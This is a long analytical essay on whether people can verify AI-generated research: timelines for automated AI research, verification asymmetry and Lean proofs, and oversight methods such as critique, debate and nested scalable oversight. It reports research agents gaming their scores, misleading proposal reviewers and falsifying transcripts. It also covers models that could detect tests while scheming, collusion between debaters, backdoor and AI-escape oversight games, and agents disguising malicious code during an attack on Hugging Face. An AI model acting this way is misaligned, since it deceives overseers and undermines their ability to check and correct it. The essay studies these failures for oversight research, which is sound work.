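| Benjamin Todd | Autumn 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's research, then nearly automates it | Mid-2027, then perhaps the end of 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI progress goes on accelerating | About two thirds, with no single date |

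Most of these forecasts predate METR's report. thezvi says the report led many people to expect faster progress, though he adjusted his own expectations only slightly because he already expected something similar. He describes a doubled pace as several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. METR's finding may partly explain the recent rise in Christiano's estimate, since he cited a doubling of the pace, but he had also watched AI transform mathematics in October.

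METR's report gives forecasters fairly strong evidence about how soon AI research will be much faster. It is weaker evidence about how soon AI systems will work without people, because most of the gain came from AI assisting people. It provides very little evidence about when AI systems will surpass the best lawyer or physician, which the Forecasting Research Institute's question also requires.

### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

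Clark thinks it more likely than not that AI systems will build their own successors by the end of 2028, whereas the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel doesn't expect AGI until 2050. One person could hold both views, because Clark's forecast only requires a system to be good enough at one kind of work, while the panel's definition of AGI requires AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

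A requirement that covers every occupation is met only when the slowest one meets the standard. If 100 occupations each had a 99 per cent chance of meeting the standard by some year, and these chances were independent, the chance that all 100 had met it by then would be only about 37 per cent. In reality, progress in one occupation usually makes progress in others more likely, so the effect is smaller, but it still pushes the date back.

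The panel's median of 2050 can make AGI seem closer than the panel expects, because that median assumes AGI arrives before 2100. The panel considered that 80 per cent likely, which implies about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The date by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not is therefore later than 2050.

The two Metaculus questions show the effect of a definition more clearly, because they come from the same site at the same time. The stricter question's median is four years later. Among other things, it requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. A system could do superhuman AI research without being able to do that, and the date would still be 2032 or later if robotics progressed slowly. In comparison, experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel differed by only three years on an identical question.

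Some forecasters would disagree with Clark under any definition, because they expect AI to get stuck before it can do original research. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Clark and OpenAI have better information about current systems than most of the panel, but they also have a commercial interest in people believing that those systems will soon be very powerful. Anthropic is preparing to sell its shares to the public this month.

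Even the forecasts about AI research predict different things. OpenAI's automated researcher could be useful without being better than OpenAI's best staff. An AI system could build a successor by trying very many mediocre ideas, which would fit Clark's description but not the definition of superhuman research ability. Automation might therefore arrive a year or more before superhuman research, or after it if companies keep people in charge of decisions that AI systems could already make better.

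If AI research becomes superhuman soon after companies automate it, dates around 2027 to 2029 are plausible. They are far from certain, because the present trend would have to continue through parts of research that current systems do poorly. A forecaster who gives more weight to the shadow evaluations than to the automation index could reasonably expect the early 2030s. Given the evidence from Anthropic, it is harder to be confident in a date after 2040, at least for AI research alone.

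Almost nobody forecasts when people will be able to check superhuman research. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI intends its automated researcher to advance alignment as well as deep learning. The March 2028 target is for building the researcher, and there is no target date for being able to trust its alignment work. Christiano comes closest to a forecast when he doubts that any current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, but he doesn't say when those odds might improve.

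A forecasting site could ask what year human reviewers, with AI assistance, will first catch nine out of ten flaws planted in research by the newest models. It could ask separately about flaws that reduce performance and flaws that make the next model unsafe. If the median forecast for unsafe flaws were 2027, Clark's forecast of 60 per cent by the end of 2028 would still leave companies some time to adopt the better checks. If the median were 2035, companies would probably have to choose between slowing down and building on work they couldn't check.

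## Is research easier to check than to do?

People could fall far behind AI systems in research ability and still check the systems' work, if checking took much less skill and effort than doing the research. Leike's plan for an automated alignment researcher depends on checking being easier in this way. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gave the example of a model that writes an entire codebase. People are bad at finding every bug in that much code, but they can much more easily tell whether a possible bug is real when a second model points it out.

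### Puzzles, primes and NP

Many puzzles are easier to check than to solve. One example in Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* is Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a more extreme case. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and publishes only the product, finding the two primes is practically impossible. Anyone who did find them could prove it in a split second by multiplying them.

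Computer scientists have made the idea precise. A problem with a yes-or-no answer belongs to the class NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is a short proof of it that a computer can check quickly. (Quickly means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) It belongs to the class P if a computer can quickly find the answer unaided. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP contains problems that are not in P, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

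Suppose a warehouse worker has 40 boxes of different weights and wants to know whether she can divide them into two piles of equal weight. There are about 550 billion ways to divide them. Some methods avoid trying every one, but no known method stays fast for every large set of boxes. If a colleague shows her two equal piles, she only has to weigh them to check. If no equal division exists, the colleague may have no easy way to show her that, because no one has found a way to give a short proof in every such case.

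AI research involves both kinds of claim. A few training runs can show that a method cuts costs. But no number of good answers can fully prove that the method leaves no harmful behavior in the model, because that claim covers every situation the model might encounter, and a single bad answer would disprove it.

### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the appeal to NP is close to circular. NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that solutions are easy to check in general. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually halts. Anyone can do this, for instance by writing a program that prints a single word and stops, but Turing proved that no general method can check whether an arbitrary program halts.

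The counterexample is much weaker if the checker can choose what to accept. A manager who needs a program that halts can tell her programmers to include a proof that it does, and send back any program whose proof she can't follow. She will reject some good programs, but she won't have to solve the halting problem. Leike's rule of throwing away any work that people can't rigorously evaluate has the same effect, though it also discards some real advances.

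Wentworth's objection is stronger when the author may be trying to deceive the checker. Someone who wants to hide a flaw in 5,000 lines of code needs only one good place to put it, but the reviewer has to search all the code. Leike answers that a second AI system can do the searching. This helps a great deal with each flaw the system reports, but the research lead can't tell from confirming those flaws whether there are others.

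In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano to this question. He suspects Christiano believes that checking is generally easy, which is a stronger claim than that checking is easier than producing. If checking is generally easy, people can safely delegate almost anything.

It is easy to confuse the claim that checking is easier than producing with the claim that checking is easy. A shopper can't tell whether a refrigerator will break down in six years, but she would have even less success building a better one, so it makes sense for her to buy it. She can also replace a bad refrigerator more easily than an AI company can replace a flawed flagship model.

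How much easier research is to check than to do also depends on how fast it can be done. Suppose a method takes a person 1,000 hours to develop and 100 hours to check. If agents cut development to one hour and checking still takes 100, checking goes from a tenth of the development time to 100 times the development time.

The argument from NP gives good reason to think that checking can be vastly easier than producing, and Wentworth's example shows that it isn't always. Neither shows how hard AI research is to check, which depends on the kind of research.

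### What Lean guarantees

Formal proofs are the easiest kind of research to check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements of famous open problems, requires that a solution use only Lean's standard axioms and not contain "sorry", a keyword that lets an author leave a gap in a proof to fill later.

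Anyone can run this check on an ordinary computer. Unless the kernel has a bug, it will reject any false step, including one that an AI system inserted deliberately. The result doesn't depend on the author's honesty, so Lean removes much of the difficulty that Wentworth describes.

A proof that Lean accepts could still prove the wrong theorem. When Lean subtracts one natural number from another, the answer never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. An accountant who entered revenue and costs as natural numbers could prove that revenue minus costs is never negative for any company. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't show whether the company was making money. A reader's comment on Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) also distinguishes between proving a statement and choosing the right one to prove.

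Comparing a formal statement with the intended one may take a specialist a few minutes if the theorem is simple. It took much longer for Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that the theory stands on firm mathematical foundations. That is the first half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. Five outside physicists said they were satisfied on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published.

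Even stating the problem formally is hard. The public collection marks its Yang–Mills statement as incomplete and not a valid target for a solution. Still, the five physicists had a far smaller job than reading a thousand pages of new mathematics, and the result is probably more certain than if they had read them.

### How far the mathematics of 2026 has been checked

OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, has had more scrutiny. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026), OpenAI said that its system had proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth external force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 agents working at once found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the argument into Lean and verifying it.

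The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can run the Lean check without trusting OpenAI. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved".

In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the Lean code with the paper and found that the two don't match (*Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, 2026). One lemma in the paper limits how sharply a certain function can vary. It requires control of four more derivatives of the input than of the output, but the closest theorem in the Lean code requires five, so the Lean version is weaker. For another estimate, both the result and the argument differ.

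An AI asked to translate a flawed proof into Lean may write a correct proof instead. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a false proof. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, but it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might conclude that the original argument was sound.

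They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. They object that the code guarantees nothing about the paper, so mathematicians should review the paper as they would any other. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code represents a solution. The theorem therefore has very strong support, but readers who want to know why it is true are relying on a paper that Lean hasn't checked.

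Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is in general even harder than Turing's halting problem. This means no method can work in every case, but it doesn't prevent anyone from comparing a particular lemma with its translation. When the team asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma that worried them, it found the extra derivative in less than three and a half minutes. They could then confirm the mismatch themselves, much as in Leike's example of the bug.

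In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from the same unreleased model that had produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. It isn't clear how many of those results have been confirmed by outside mathematicians. If 200 results had no Lean proof and each took a month to check, checking them all would take one specialist almost 17 years.

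Such results can be cheap to produce. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier set of ten, puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. At $150 an hour, that would pay for about 13 hours of an expert's time, or a little over an hour to read each paper.

The most recent case is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted on 20 November. He produced it with Claude and says he doesn't yet fully understand it. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, is 98 or 99 per cent confident that it is correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The same article says that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. But Hindustan Times' *Prime-number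 puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof. Both could be true if the specialists ran the code but had not yet examined the statement.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a new Navier–Stokes paper on the same day, with a proof that doesn't use the external force OpenAI's proof requires. Nobody outside their team has checked it. Part of the proof depends on a numerical certificate that they haven't released, so outsiders can't yet check it completely.

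Some AI research could be checked with formal proofs. If an agent rewrites the code that multiplies matrices, the research lead can ask for a proof that the new code gives the same answers as the old. But she can't ask for a proof that a model is honest, because nobody knows how to state that as a theorem.

### Experiments with a clear score

More AI research takes the form of experiments, and some experiments have a score that people agree on. One example is Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on training a strong model with a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising more capable AI systems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this task to agents running on Claude Opus 4.6.

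The score was the performance gap recovered:

(trained model's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's score when trained on correct answers − weak teacher's score)

If the weak teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right and the strong model could get 80 per cent if trained on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 75 per cent recovers 0.75 of the 20-point gap. The main test was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

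Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

The comparison favors the agents. The two researchers were adjusting methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to the system that scored them, which Wen and colleagues concede made their final test closer to practice material. But the best method also worked on mathematics and coding questions that the agents hadn't used to develop it, so repeated attempts don't fully explain the result. Another promising method worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

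The agents found four ways to raise their scores without doing the intended research:

- On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, and in coding they worked out which models had written each solution and which of those models tended to be right.
- They trained the same method many times from different random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.
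- They changed their answer to one test question, resubmitted everything and watched whether the score rose, which told them the correct answer.
- They ran the programs in the coding test to see whether they worked, although the task was to learn from the weak model's judgement.

The researchers had predicted none of these. When they blocked one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

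Some of the shortcuts also passed a standard check, in which researchers test a method on somewhat different questions to expose tricks that work only on the original ones. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the new questions, presumably because those questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

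They also tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within random noise. They suspect that they adapted the method badly, and they tried only one simple way of getting the model's judgements. Still, a research lead who had seen only the score on small models would have expected a much larger improvement.

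The researchers did not measure the difference, but their impression was that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent devising them. They expect this to change if training rewards only results, because training would then no longer favor methods that people can follow.

The difficult part was designing the score. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from coming up with and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. A company has to do much of this design work before the agents start, so counting only the time its staff spend on each result would understate how much work checking takes.

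### Known alignment failures

In the April study, the score measured what the researchers wanted. Alignment research usually must rely on a substitute, such as a deception benchmark that covers only some kinds of lies.

Chen and colleagues designed their August 2026 study around this problem. They chose ten known failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours developing training methods for a small model. A method had to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks together. The researchers hid another benchmark from the agents, and models trained with the leading method outscored the untreated model on it for all ten failures.

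Training against a single benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over to other tests. Using several from different sources was therefore essential.

For seven of the ten failures, the researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. They implemented the ideas and scored them on the same benchmarks. In all seven cases, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

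The human researchers, however, submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could test an idea, see its score and improve it. The agents' best result was also the highest of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by random noise with a standard deviation of about 2 points, the best would still score about 5 points above average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They take it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

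The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had trained. In a separate automated audit, with conversations of up to five turns, the treated models outperformed the untreated ones for almost every failure and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so it could have missed any misbehaviour it tends to overlook in both roles.

Chen and colleagues also tested a case closer to an AI system helping to build its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on this audit, so the audit was a weaker test than in the main study.

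Another weakness was the small size of a test. The researchers tested three general abilities to make sure the methods hadn't damaged them. The ability to follow precise instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. All ten still passed, because with 200 questions the test could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points or more. Chen and colleagues say the test could rule out a collapse but couldn't show that the abilities were unchanged.

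Tests for harmful behaviour have the same limitation. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 situations of that kind. A model that meets a million such situations a day could still fail up to about 1,000 times a day. The tests would also give no assurance about a hidden trigger that none of them contained.

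The agents can't work on failures that no benchmark measures. Some of these failures may be new, and others may have been too rare in weaker models for anyone to build a test. Chen and colleagues also worry about failures that appear only when an agent works for days, because each test of a possible fix would also take days. This could widen the lead that Lermen expects capability research to gain.

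### Open-ended and conceptual research

Most open-ended research has no agreed score, so reviewers have to judge whether an idea is good and whether the work supports it. Ideas can look better than they turn out to be. During early development of the April study, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. The agents did much worse with these than when they started from a vague direction and developed their own ideas as they worked. Many ideas that sounded well founded didn't work.

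These were preliminary runs, and human researchers have plenty of ideas that fail too. But a reviewer who approved the pool based on the write-ups would often have been wrong. In the April study, this was quick to discover because each training run took less than two hours. If a test takes a month of computing time on a large model, a company will have to rely on the write-up for much longer.

A finished paper can also conceal what the author did. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper on its method before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent an explanation afterwards. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way. After the runs, a third monitor searched the complete records, including the agents' chains of thought.

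It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases the agent retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score, in ten it created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposal. Some cases fell into more than one group. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it would emphasise in its description how generic its data was, and a reviewer who saw only that description would have found nothing wrong.

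The cheating rarely helped. Of the 39 methods in which the monitor caught it, only one reached the top three for its failure, and the researchers reported none of them. But the monitor may have missed other cases. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so a more determined agent might leave less evidence in its records.

Lucky reruns are especially hard to detect from a paper. If an agent trains a model 40 times and describes only the best run, everything in the paper may be accurate, and the other 39 runs appear only in the logs. The mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code is a related problem, though nobody has suggested it was deliberate. In both cases a reviewer needs the logs or code as well as the paper, and these are usually much longer.

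Expert readers can reject a poor paper without finding every fault in it, as they did in the two shadow evaluations. But for research beyond anything people have done, a company would have no readers who knew the subject that well.

Conceptual research is harder still to check, because there may be no logs or experiments to examine. Suppose an agent argues that a monitor which catches deception in today's models will also catch it in much more capable ones, because complicated deception requires a lot of written reasoning. The research lead can check whether the conclusion follows and whether current models need that much written reasoning to deceive in complicated ways. But she can't test the future models, and the argument fails if they learn to do the same reasoning without writing it down.

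She would probably see the problem at once if a critic pointed it out, just as a programmer can recognise a bug that someone else has found. Checking an objection is often much easier than thinking of it. But if no critic objects, the argument may be sound or the critics may all have missed the same false premise, and she would have no equivalent of Lean to check which is the case.

How much easier AI research is to check than to do therefore depends on the kind of research. Given a good test, people can often check whether a method improves performance with far less work than it took to invent the method. Much of the research that determines whether the next model is safe belongs to the two kinds in the lower half of this table.

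| Kind of research | What reviewers can check | Who can check it | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Whether the stated theorem follows from the axioms | A computer running Lean, with specialists to compare the formal statement with the intended one | A statement that means something else, or errors in the written version of the proof |
| Experiments with a clear score | Whether the score improves on new data and other models | Automated tests, with people to design them and read the methods | Shortcuts that also work on the test data, lucky runs, and gains that disappear in production models |
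| Known alignment failures | Whether a particular failure becomes less common on several benchmarks and in audits | Automated tests and AI auditors, with people to choose what they test | Failures without a benchmark, rare or slow failures, and damage too small for the tests to detect |
| Open-ended and conceptual research | Whether the code and logs match the paper, whether others can reproduce the results, and whether each step of an argument follows | Experts in the subject, with AI critics to suggest objections | Selective or misleading descriptions, and false premises that the author and every reviewer accept |

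## Can AI systems check the work of other AI systems?

AI systems already do much of the checking of AI research. At Anthropic, AI monitors searched research agents' records for cheating, and AI auditors tested the models those agents had trained. A company can run more of these checks as its output grows, but it needs to know how much they miss. This is hardest to find out when the system that did the work is more capable than the one checking it.

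### Critique, debate and weak-to-strong training

The simplest approach is critique. The research lead gives a second model the write-up, code and logs for a new training method and asks what is wrong with them. The model returns specific objections, for example that an average leaves out the training runs that crashed. She checks each objection, discards the mistaken ones and decides whether the rest are serious enough to reject the method. In 2022, William Saunders, Jan Leike and others at OpenAI trained models to write such criticisms, which helped people find 50 per cent more flaws.

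Critique depends on the critic finding and reporting the flaws that matter, and on the research lead recognising them. What the critic finds may depend on how it is asked. Transformer describes users of Claude Opus 4.5 who spotted glaring problems that the model had failed to flag, but that it identified immediately when asked about them directly. A company can easily automate a general request to look for problems, but that may work less well than a question from someone who already suspects one.

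In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems take opposite sides of a question, such as whether a new method is safe to use, and a weaker judge decides which is right. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues ran three-round debates. Each debater could read everything the other had argued so far, and the judge read the whole transcript before choosing a side. The debaters search for flaws in each other's arguments, so the judge only has to check the ones they point out. If one debater claims that no training run failed and the other names one that did, the judge can look up that run.

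Debate assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against an equally capable opponent, and that the debaters really oppose each other. Engels and colleagues note that advanced systems might collude to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

Weak-to-strong training produces a better judge instead of helping the existing one. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023. A weak supervisor labels examples, getting some wrong, and a stronger model trains on those labels.

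Suppose a reviewer labels 1,000 pieces of code as safe or unsafe and gets 150 wrong, and a stronger model is then trained on those labels. If the mistakes are scattered, the clearest pattern in the labels is still the difference between safe and unsafe code. The stronger model may already be able to recognize that difference from its earlier training, so it can become better at reviewing code than the original reviewer. But if the reviewer wrongly approved 150 programs because they had confident comments, the model may learn to approve code with confident comments. This training method assumes that the model will learn the distinction the reviewer was trying to make rather than reproduce the reviewer's mistakes.

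Anthropic's automated researchers closed almost the whole gap between teacher and student on one such task, but they relied on a score based on correct answers. Nobody would have those answers for research beyond human ability.

### What happens as the gap widens

Engels and colleagues estimated how oversight changes as the author becomes more capable than the checker. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. The chance that a checker with rating *G* beats an author with rating *H* is

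1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A checker and its opponent with equal ratings are equally likely to win, while a checker rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins about 9 per cent of the time. The researchers used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, as a rough measure of general ability. They had models play four games and estimated how skill in each role rises with general ability.

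| Game | What the checker has to do | Estimated success when the author is 400 points more capable | Who gains more from greater ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% | Checker |
| Mafia | Help a group of players find the one secretly eliminating them | 13.5% | Checker |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour planted in a program | 10.0% | Author |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% | Checker |

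The result for debate is worse than it looks, because a judge would be right half the time by guessing. More encouragingly, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set of questions, performance was mostly flat as judges and debaters became more capable.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to reviewing research. The estimate of 10 per cent depends heavily on extrapolation, since in the games the models actually played, even the strongest authors didn't do much better than 50 per cent against the weakest reviewers. More capable authors succeeded more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were harder to spot. But the programs were short and the backdoors were often obvious to people, whereas a real one might be spread across many files.

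The models in these games date from early 2025 or before, are much weaker than today's, and were told to act as adversaries. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how well a present-day model could check GPT-6 Astra. The more useful finding is that success generally fell as the gap widened, at a rate that depended on the game.

A company might avoid a wide gap between checker and author by using a chain of models, each checking one slightly more capable than itself. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. In a game that gives the checker a 400-point advantage, it would beat an equally capable author ten times in eleven. If both roles gain equally from greater ability, the checker would beat an author 800 points more capable 9 per cent of the time.

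With one intermediate model, there are two checks, each covering a gap of 400 points, which cancels the checker's advantage. Each check succeeds half the time, so the chain succeeds 25 per cent of the time. With four checks, each covers a gap of 200 points and succeeds 76 per cent of the time, so the chain succeeds 33 per cent of the time. A fifth check would slightly lower the chain's success rate, because it adds another chance to fail.

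If the game gave the checker no advantage, a single check would succeed about 1 per cent of the time and a chain would do even worse. Leike's plan partly relies on small steps between generations, which therefore help only if checking is already easier than deceiving the checker. Multiplying the chances of success also assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues warn that in practice one step may affect another, so errors could build up or partly cancel out.

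### Why three checks may be little better than one

The most important work for AI systems to check may be the evidence about their successors' safety. In a staged handover, each generation of agents would help estimate how likely it is that the next model is not scheming. They would test the new model's behaviour, look for signs of deception in its internal activity and combine the results into an overall safety assessment. That assessment could be badly wrong even if every agent that worked on it was honest.

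The errors that remain after training tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent testing a new model might put the words "scheming test" in the name of a file that the model can read. The model could then detect the test and behave well because of it.

In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes like these. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory undermined it. But a company that mistakes a scheming model for a safe one may not get a chance to correct the error.

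The usual remedy for an unreliable check is to add more checks. If three independent reviewers each miss a flaw 10 per cent of the time, all three will miss it 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But reviewers built from the same model, or trained on similar data, may not be independent. Suppose they have a blind spot that makes them all fail together in 5 per cent of cases, and that each still misses 10 per cent overall. In the remaining 95 per cent of cases, each must then miss about 5.3 per cent. The chance that all three miss a flaw is

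0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05.

| Number of checks | All miss the flaw, if independent | All miss the flaw, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

Out of 1,000 flawed results, one would get past three independent reviewers, but about 50 would get past three reviewers that share a blind spot. Adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot would hardly reduce that number.

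To discover this, the company has to give all the reviewers the same planted flaws and count how many get past all of them. Testing each reviewer separately wouldn't reveal it, because each one misses 10 per cent in both cases. With 100 planted flaws, independent reviewers would most likely let none through, while reviewers with the blind spot would let through about five. The test works only if the planted flaws include the kind the reviewers can't see.

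Different pieces of evidence can share a blind spot too. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model is scheming, and its agents write ten papers, each testing the model for scheming. A safe model would pass every test, while a scheming model would have a one in three chance of passing each. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 236,000.

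Suppose all ten papers assume that the model can't tell when it is in a test. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a scheming model can tell, and would therefore pass every test, the chance that the model is scheming falls only to about 1 in 41. The assessment would then be far too confident, even if each paper were accurate about its own experiment.

Debate doesn't obviously solve this problem. It works best for arguments in which each step follows from the one before, because a judge can reject the whole argument after finding one false step. A safety assessment instead combines many uncertain results. Even if the debaters agreed about all ten papers, the judge might still have to decide how much the papers depend on the same assumption, and experts disagree about questions like that.

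Human reviewers also share assumptions, as physicists did when they believed in the aether. A company could reduce the blind spots its AI reviewers share by using models from several developers and methods that fail for different reasons, such as tests of behaviour and measurements of internal activity. But developers train their models on much of the same public text, so models from different developers may still share some blind spots.

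### AI reviewers of research papers

In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI tools for every stage of research and concluded that these tools produce plausible work faster than they can verify it. One system, FARS, wrote 100 papers in 228 hours and used 11.4 billion tokens, or 114 million per paper. At the reading speed Lermen assumed, a person would need almost four working years to read all the tokens used for one paper.

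An AI reviewer could read all of this research but might not notice what was wrong with it. According to Kong and colleagues, leading models still miss hidden errors, and automated reviews can be coherent but too lenient or easy to manipulate. Papers can also be misleading in ways that are hard to see from the text. For example, generated code may run without errors but implement a different algorithm from the intended one.

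Another system, ARIS, ran more than 20 experiments overnight, removed claims that its evidence didn't support, and raised a draft's review score from 5.0 to 7.5 through repeated review and revision. Removing unsupported claims is an improvement, but the higher score is harder to interpret, because a system that repeatedly revises a paper to satisfy a reviewer may also learn what that reviewer overlooks.

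To rely on an AI reviewer, a research lead needs to know how many decisive flaws it catches and how many sound papers it wrongly rejects. Imagine 100 papers, 20 of which have a decisive flaw. A good reviewer flags 16 of the flawed papers and eight of the sound ones, so her experts have 24 papers to examine and four flawed ones get through. A lenient reviewer flags six flawed papers and one sound one, so her experts have only seven to examine, but 14 flawed ones get through. If she judged the reviewers only by the papers they flagged, she would wrongly choose the lenient one, because six of its seven flags are correct, compared with 16 of the good reviewer's 24.

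Kong and colleagues find that AI does best on structured tasks with an outside check on the answer, and much worse when a task requires judgement about what is new or important. This suggests that AI reviewers should rerun the code and compare the results with the paper, while people judge whether the experiment answers the question.

### The audit of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail how people used AI to check the work of other AI systems.

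The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if each had only a million tokens, one full-time reader would need more than 40 years to read them all.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large groups of other agents. This used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The agents looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to read. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to understand. To find out what was in the original AI work, the investigators had to check the agents' analysis of it too.

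They caught some serious errors, though not always quickly. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early version of a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. METR expects other errors went unnoticed. A search for transcripts that agents had falsified found 96, about 7 per cent of the total, but it missed several, including one by the agent that had set up the main message board.

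GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and the first reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then asked a second reviewer to look again, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because other agents had approved it. Both reviewers were too charitable, and the second check made the result worse. One example can't show how often this happens, but it is what we would expect if the reviewers shared a blind spot.

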